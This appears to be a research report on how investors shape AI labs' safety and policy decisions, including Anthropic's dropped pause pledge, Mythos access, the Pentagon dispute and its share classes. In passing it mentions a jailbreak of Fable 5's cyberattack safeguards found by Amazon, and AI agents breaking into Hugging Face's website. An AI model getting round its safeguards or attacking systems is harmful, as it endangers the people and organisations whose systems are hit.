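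The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model's files against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

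Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason to give up a pause, since a lab that can't rule out a danger could also choose to wait. Anthropic says it took the cautious view in such cases and added the safeguards. The third reason is stronger. If nobody can build the required safeguards, a lab that promises to wait for them is agreeing to stop indefinitely, and if it stops alone, it leaves frontier development to its competitors.

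Anthropic was blunter in comments to Business Insider, saying that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

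Anthropic has replaced the promise with two published lists of safety measures, one that it plans to carry out whatever other labs do and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the whole industry. It also sets public goals for its safety work and grades its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

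#### Did investors want the promise gone?

Twelve days before the change, Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) put its revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year, so the new investors were paying about 27 times annual revenue. Investors pay that much only when they expect a company to grow. An indefinite pause could have destroyed much of the value of their shares and would have cost far more than the 90-day delay, which Anthropic could easily afford.

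But the investors bought those shares while the promise was still in force, as did everyone else who had invested since September 2023. Anthropic's valuation rose many times over in that period, so it evidently didn't need to drop the promise to raise money. Perhaps investors thought the promise would never constrain the company, or some of them knew that a change was coming. No public document or testimony shows that an investor asked for the change.

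Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on outside investors. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive expressed similar doubts about whether any one company could slow down without regulation. Competition seems to make a unilateral pause unattractive even to a lab that doesn't have to raise money. An independent lab also has to worry that if it falls behind, it may be unable to finance its next model. Investors can therefore add to a lab's fear of competition even if they never mention safety.

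The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this explanation incomplete but not wrong. He reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now expect its safety work never to interfere much with its business plans. They have a point, because the original promise was only valuable if Anthropic would keep it even when doing so became expensive.

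#### The MisAnthropic Statement

The criticism returned nine months later, just before Anthropic's public offering, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent signers published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to "court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

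More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some signers otherwise disagree about AI. Nate Soares leads an institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, while Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to develop faster. A few signers have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

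The statement is evidence that many serious people distrust Anthropic's commitments, but it doesn't claim that investors caused the change. Instead, it describes Anthropic as using a reputation for safety to attract investors. Its charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is partly fair. Anthropic announced the new policy publicly and explained it at length, but the announcement never used the word "pause", and readers had to look elsewhere for a plain admission that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

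Amodei answered the broader criticism the next day, at the Nasdaq ceremony for Anthropic's first day of trading. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and that it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Taken literally, this is another unilateral promise to wait, but he made it in a speech, without the thresholds and procedures of the policy that Anthropic had dropped. It is also in tension with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

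Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. Anthropic has been publicly traded for barely two weeks, so nobody has yet seen how it would respond to such pressure.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after the policy change, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

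Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside "launch partners" and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

This looks like real restraint, because Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to everyone else. But it may instead have lacked the computing capacity to sell Mythos widely. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some government officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that the White House rejected its plan to add about 70 companies. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the officials were right, Anthropic gave up fewer sales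 than it seemed to. But a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic wanted to add companies, or why it built new safeguards before a wider release.

The restriction lasted about nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyberattacks, to the general public on June 9. Holding back its strongest model didn't stop Anthropic's growth. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter that contained those nine weeks, though it might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale.

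#### Security need or ownership

Several launch partners were also Anthropic shareholders, which raises the possibility that Anthropic was rewarding its investors.

| Launch partner | Known investor in Anthropic by April 2026? | Why its security matters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Yes, through Amazon | Runs other companies' systems in its cloud |
| Google | Yes | Cloud, web browser, phone software |
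| Microsoft | Yes | Windows and cloud |
| Nvidia | Yes | AI chips and the software that runs them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | Largest US bank |
| Cisco | Yes, through its investment arm in 2025 | Network equipment |
| Broadcom | No; it bought shares in November 2026 | Chips and business software |
| Apple | No | Phone and computer software |
| CrowdStrike | No | Security software |
| Palo Alto Networks | No | Security software |
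| Linux Foundation | No | Supports widely used open-source software |

Six of the eleven were investors. Company size could explain the overlap without any favouritism, because the largest technology companies can afford to invest billions in a lab and also make software that much of the world depends on.

Of the 39 investors Anthropic named in its February 2026 round, only JPMorgan, Microsoft and Nvidia became launch partners. GIC and Coatue, which led the round, did not, and neither did Blackstone or TPG. So owning shares was not enough to become a partner. This is only modest evidence against favouritism, because an investment fund has little software of its own that others depend on, and Anthropic would have struggled to justify including one.

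A fairer test compares similar organizations that differ in whether they own shares in the lab. Five major Wall Street banks allow a small test of this kind. Units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley bought Anthropic shares in February, while Anthropic's announcement of that funding round did not name Citigroup or Bank of America. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that by April 13 all five were testing Mythos or about to. Owning shares gave Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley no visible advantage over Citigroup and Bank of America.

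The US government seems to have mattered more to the banks' access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the large banks to Washington that month, warned them to take Mythos seriously and encouraged them to use it to look for flaws. According to RTÉ, the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon couldn't. Starling Insights reports that banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access at that point, so access differed more by the banks' nationality than by ownership.

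JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners and the only one whose access Anthropic had confirmed. Some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so JPMorgan may have had a head start over other banks. Its size would explain the choice, and so would its existing interest in security, since it had made part of its investment through the Security and Resiliency Initiative. Goldman and Morgan Stanley were also investors but were not launch partners, so a rule of favouring shareholders wouldn't explain why JPMorgan came first.

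The free use was probably a small benefit. Split equally, the $100 million would have come to about $2 million for each of the 51 or so original organizations, which is trivial for a large bank or cloud company. Early knowledge of flaws in their own systems was worth more, and the repairs also benefited anyone who relies on those systems.

For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it is harder to tell whether they got access to Mythos because they owned shares in Anthropic or because they needed it, since the list included no comparable cloud company without shares. Anthropic also made the model available to participants through all three companies' clouds, as well as its own service, even though it considered the model too dangerous for general sale. This is consistent with the wish for simultaneous access that the FTC found at one cloud company, but participants that already ran their systems in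 those clouds would also have wanted to use the model there.

Later additions suggest more clearly that Anthropic granted access based on security need. In June, it invited another 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power and water utilities and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Few if any of them could have been shareholders. By October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, which left Anthropic less room to hand-pick recipients than invitations did.

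*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access at the US government's request. American officials suspected a South Korean company on the list of having ties to China. Some news accounts suggested that it was SK Telecom, which had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. SK said there was no basis for linking it to China. If those accounts are right, the company's investment did not protect its access.

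### Amazon's warning and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, helped bring about one major restriction, apparently without acknowledging any such aim. Within two days of Fable 5's launch on June 9, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could give users information for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so the same day, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

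The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove its models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. An official letter then barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national without approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

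Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models across the industry. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Amazon had a lot to lose, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, and it earned money from reselling Claude. A shareholder that cared only about its stake would have told Anthropic and nobody else. But Amazon also runs computer systems for much of the economy, so it had reason to fear a wave of AI-assisted attacks. It also sells its own models and had promised money to OpenAI, so its decision to tell others could be read as an attempt to hurt a competitor.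 But Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about all frontier models, not only Anthropic's, though the sources for that account may have wanted to present him well.

Jassy may not have expected anything so drastic. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. The officials had other reasons to act. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported causes. Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting since February over military use of Claude.

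The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so it was not singling out Amazon's portfolio. Jassy's warning probably affected when and how abruptly the government acted against Fable 5, but officials were already so worried that they might well have restricted the model without it.

Amazon needed no vote, board seat or contractual right to do what it did. It had skilled testers, early use of the model as a reseller and customer, and a chief executive with access to the cabinet. These advantages came from Amazon's own business and standing, and its stake in Anthropic added little to them.

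### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman made the most explicit claim of putting safety ahead of investors when he said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not offer shares that year. This was not a release decision, since a lab can keep releasing models while it postpones a share sale. But postponing the sale also postpones the pressure that analysts' forecasts and quarterly results can put on release decisions.

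Sam Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" for OpenAI. He wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require and how industry and governments could cooperate, and said he was happy to do that as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face's website.

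OpenAI had other reasons to wait. The New York Times had reported on June 25 that the company was leaning towards a 2027 offering, largely because SpaceX's shares rose after its own offering and then fell quickly. Ma writes that war with Iran and rising oil prices had also unsettled markets. The June report came before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the resignation in September, so those events can't be why OpenAI began leaning towards a delay, though they may have made the decision final.

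OpenAI could afford to wait after its March funding round. Going ahead would also have meant describing the Hugging Face attack to share buyers while the public was still alarmed about it, which was both a safety reason and a commercial reason to wait. The market explanation looks weaker in hindsight because Anthropic's offering succeeded in November, but Altman couldn't have known that in September.

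OpenAI may have to wait longer for the conditional $35 billion of Amazon's investment because its public offering is delayed. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, points out that investors have put more than $180 billion into the company and that a public offering would let them sell more easily. She also wonders whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

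It is unclear whether the investors objected. Those who bought in March would not have wanted a rushed offering at a lower price, and Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure over the timing. Investors who wanted to sell soon had reason to prefer an earlier offering. If they pushed for a 2026 listing, the decision shows that they couldn't force one, but many shareholders would recommend postponing a sale in a bad market.

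### Grading the evidence

In the table, "documented" means that a contract, an official record, testimony or a participant's public statement shows investor influence. "Reported" means that journalists describe such influence, citing unnamed sources. "Inferred" means that investors had a motive and the circumstances fit, but no document or witness links them to the decision. "Absent" means that nothing public points to investor influence beyond a general interest in profit, though investors may still have exerted it in private conversations.

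| Case | Who decided | What was at stake financially | Evidence of investor influence | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Bing's position against Google | Documented: the investor ran the test itself | Microsoft's access to the model and its rivalry with Google |
| GPT-4o's one-week tests, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Customers and publicity | Absent | Competition and a fixed launch date |
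| Shorter testing, 2025 | OpenAI | Customers | Absent | Competition, with some help from automation |
| Dropped promise to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic | Growth behind a $380 billion valuation | Inferred | Competition, weak regulation and safeguards that one lab couldn't build |
| Limited release of Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Nine weeks of general sales | Absent | Danger of cyberattacks |
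| Early access to Mythos | Anthropic, in consultation with US officials | Early repairs and a share of $100 million in free use | Inferred, and weak | Security need |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | Sales of a new model shortly before a public offering | Reported, and towards restriction | Officials' existing fears, with Amazon's warning as the trigger |
| OpenAI's postponed listing, September 2026 | Altman announced it for OpenAI | Up to $35 billion from Amazon, and investors' chance to sell | Absent | A mixture of safety concerns and poor market conditions |

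## How investors affect what labs ask of governments

A lab's release decisions depend partly on governments, which can require safety tests, restrict a model (as US officials did with Fable 5), or refuse to buy from a lab whose rules they dislike. An investor who wants fewer limits on AI can therefore try to change the law instead of arguing with a lab about one model. Investors can lobby and fund election campaigns themselves, or press a lab to change what it asks of governments. A lab that expects investors to object may also soften its position before they do.

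Investors' own political spending is the easiest form of influence to prove, because US law makes many political groups name their donors. Investors usually press labs in private, so proving that they did takes documents, testimony or reporting from people involved. Proving that the pressure worked also requires a change in the lab's position that nothing else explains well. A lab that changes its position before investors press it leaves the least evidence. An internal memo showing that the lab weighed investors' likely reactions would prove their influence. Without one, the best sign would be a position that softened shortly before the lab needed money, though such a change could have other causes.

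### Political money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has to disclose its donors, unlike some non-profits that spend on politics. Two rival networks of these groups did most of the AI industry's spending on the November 2026 congressional elections.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, which co-led OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two men gave $25 million each,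 and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. NOTUS also lists the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the main donors in 2025.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic had given it $20 million by March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

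Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, lists $65 million in two dormant Meta committees and only $1.9 million in spending.

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both sides of the argument. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The rest presumably includes unspent cash, spending on state campaigns and the work of the non-profits.

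By late June, groups in favour of regulation had spent nearly $28 million and groups that wanted lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer.

#### What the money bought

The table shows some of the races in which the two networks spent heavily or took opposite sides.

| Race | Leading the Future and its allies | Public First | Result |
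|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District, House | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | About $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District, House | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint conceded |
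| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores is a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, more than two-fifths of their primary spending. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the group's donors removed a prominent opponent without gaining an obvious ally. Other legislators might still have learned from the race that sponsoring an AI law can draw heavy spending against them. That would matter even if it never showed up in an election result.

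After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and linked this to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. Leading the Future's general-election money went mostly to safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent attacked her over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

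Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, so its donors will have to give again if they want to spend as much in 2028.

These donations are good evidence that people with money in AI labs tried to change the law, but weaker evidence about the labs themselves. Andreessen and Horowitz are investors with no job at OpenAI, so their gifts needn't reflect its policy. Brockman is harder to classify because he helps run OpenAI, and his gift could reflect the views of its management as easily as those of its shareholders.

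### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the best-documented case of investors pressing a lab over its dealings with government. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses". *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that defence officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal.

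Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, 2026 to remove the restrictions. The day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei said that the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either point and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which he said would require every government contractor to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no such power outside defence contracts.

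The military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Investors were more worried about losing other customers. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, then an annualized $19 billion, and these customers might also do business with the government or want to avoid angering it. Losing a tenth of the roughly $15 billion they spent a year would have cost Anthropic over seven times as much as losing the contract.

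#### Who urged a settlement

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the fullest account of what investors did. Amodei discussed the dispute with several major investors and partners, including Amazon's Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Seven people told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for Anthropic but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon.

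Investors urged Anthropic to settle, but these accounts don't describe any of them telling the company to drop its two restrictions. The investors wanted to avoid the supply-chain designation, and some blamed Amodei's manner more than his position. One person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

Investors also disagreed with one another. Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position, and J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds pointed out that America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Several of the six may have had little influence, because some had invested only through intermediary funds and one had recently sold. Anthropic had about 270 shareholders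 besides the largest ones.

Amazon's behaviour is harder to interpret. When Anthropic came up at a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two of Albergotti's sources. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, but it also had reasons not to quarrel with Hegseth, because it was a military supplier and Anthropic's classified work ran through its cloud. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon to express concern about the designation, but the letter didn't name Anthropic. Another investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to keep quiet, so their public silence doesn't show that they opposed the company.

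#### What Anthropic did

Amodei told investors that Anthropic would keep looking for a solution, and talks with the Pentagon continued. The company kept both restrictions. After the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, it went to court. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

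Holding firm doesn't seem to have done Anthropic the commercial damage that investors feared. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store within days of the deadline, and the company's revenue kept growing quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Some of the investors acknowledged to Reuters that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Staff had helped reverse a board decision at OpenAI in 2023, and at Anthropic they seem to have made it harder for investors to get a compromise.

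Anthropic was also in an unusually strong position. It was growing quickly and had just raised $30 billion, and the contract was small. A lab that needed its investors' next payment to survive might have accepted the Pentagon's wording.

### What Anthropic told share buyers

Eight months later, Anthropic had to explain its politics to prospective shareholders. Its prospectus warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Anthropic told investors that it did not plan to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026).

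Anthropic also said in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that Anthropic adjusts its advocacy to please shareholders. A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had to disclose the danger of a political backlash if it meant to keep provoking one. But a company that cared only about the offering price could have promised to stay out of politics.

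A clear warning also affects who buys the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because of its public benefit status, particularly after the Pentagon dispute. Investors who strongly object to the company's politics can stay away, leaving shareholders who bought knowing about the problem. Those shareholders will find it harder to complain later that Anthropic misled them, though they can still complain that its politics cost them money.

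The tone of the prospectus is a more likely example of Anthropic adjusting to investors in advance. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, treating problems of controlling AI as mostly ordinary ones and playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors influenced how Anthropic described its mission even though its stated policy stayed the same. But lawyers edit a prospectus heavily, and he is comparing it with Anthropic's other public writing, which has different readers.

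### The labs' positions on AI laws

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and endorsed SB 53, a much weaker one that took effect in 2026. Its opposition to SB 1047 softened after legislators amended the bill, and before the veto Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

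OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat labs as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, but it was also setting up committees to support candidates who wanted lighter state rules.

The labs differed more clearly over federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state rules on frontier models, and Meta has complained about a patchwork of state laws. That June, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He also wanted a federal law, but one that required labs to disclose their safety practices, and he didn't want states to be barred from regulating AI before it existed.

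OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, while also asking for a national law. Google and Meta were less visible in that debate. Six months later, the super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped to finance spent more than $8 million against one of the law's authors. The political spending of a lab's wealthiest backers can therefore conflict with the lab's stated position.

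### Shared owners and opposite positions

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for different things even though several investors, including Microsoft, Blackstone and TPG, own shares in both, which suggests that owners don't decide what a lab asks for. The two labs disagreed over SB 53 and over how far Congress should override the states. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon to supply AI for classified work on the same Friday that Anthropic's deadline expired without one. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so both labs claimed similar limits.

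Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and owns all of Google DeepMind. It wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models while Anthropic's chief executive was defending the states' right to pass them. Google evidently could not, or did not try to, bring Anthropic's position into line with its own, which fits with its having no votes at Anthropic.

Ownership alone can't explain these differences, but it could explain part of them because the two labs' owners overlap only partly. A16z backs OpenAI but is not known to own shares in Anthropic, and many of the shared investors hold very small stakes. Comparing two labs with nearly identical owners would be a better test, but no such pair exists.

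### Who gains from safety laws

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects large companies. Complying with a law has fixed costs, which a large lab can absorb more easily than a small one. If a law cost each company $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its annualized third-quarter revenue on compliance, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 20%. On this view, Anthropic asks for rules because they would keep smaller rivals out.

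This explanation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties apply only to the largest developers, so the start-up in the example would pay almost nothing. It also doesn't match how most of the large labs have behaved. OpenAI, Google and Meta are as well established as Anthropic and would gain the same protection, but all three have asked for relief from state laws or funded campaigns against those laws.

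A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. A law that requires roughly what Anthropic already does adds little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of a less careful competitor. Consistent with this, Anthropic resisted the stricter California bill and endorsed the milder one. But a lab that sincerely wanted workable rules might have done the same.

The rival accusation is that opposition to safety laws serves investors. This is clearly plausible for Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm owns shares in OpenAI and in many younger companies that build on AI. Rules that delayed new models or made them more expensive could lower the value of much of what the firm owns. But their sincere beliefs about innovation could lead them to the same position, so their donations aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

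Not all investors act as if they share this interest. Investors kept buying Anthropic's shares while it campaigned for regulation. Its valuation nearly tripled between February and November 2026, so the campaign did not prevent it from raising money on very good terms.

Investors may even gain from a law that binds every lab, since a delay hurts a lab much less when its competitors have to wait too. Those with shares in several labs have the most reason to welcome such a law. A firm like a16z has less reason to, because the smaller companies it invests in want new models as soon as possible, whichever lab makes them.

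Neither explanation easily accounts for Anthropic's behaviour towards the Pentagon. Its two restrictions did not burden competitors, and keeping them put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic gained admirers and customers from the dispute, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he refused.

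## How Anthropic separates ownership from control

Anthropic could resist investors who wanted a settlement with the Pentagon partly because they had little power to replace its directors, and they have had even less since the public offering. Two special shares with no claim on profits normally decide who sits on the board, and the billions of shares that do have a claim normally can't win any seats. The founders control one special share, and a trust holds the other.

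### Five classes of shares

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in the prospectus. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
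| N | Mainly strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

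The general vote covers most shareholder questions, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Class T doesn't vote on these, so the founders' 50.1% can't meaningfully be added to the trust's majority of the board.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, which can give money to charities or support the company's mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price and, like Amazon's shares, give no one additional votes.

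Employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a rival such as OpenAI. Rijo found this unusual condition in the documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus.

### The founders' controlling share

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Its sources said the founders' new votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

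Founders of technology companies often keep control with shares that carry ten votes each, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. But founders with ten-vote shares usually lose voting power when they sell those shares or give them away, and Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic's Class F stock avoids this problem because it carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many other shares the company issues. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Class F votes.

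Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price. After the promised donations, each would have about $4 billion left. A founder who gave away 98% would have about $400 million in shares and one-seventh of a controlling vote.

The arrangement protects the founders' votes from the market, but not their wealth. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. Most of that money would have gone to charity, but a founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to mind the loss.

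#### How the seven founders vote

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This rule matters mainly if someone abstains or leaves, because seven yes-or-no votes can't tie. If six founders remained and split three to three, Class A shareholders would decide the question.

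Two charities that own Anthropic shares have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote their stock, according to Rijo.

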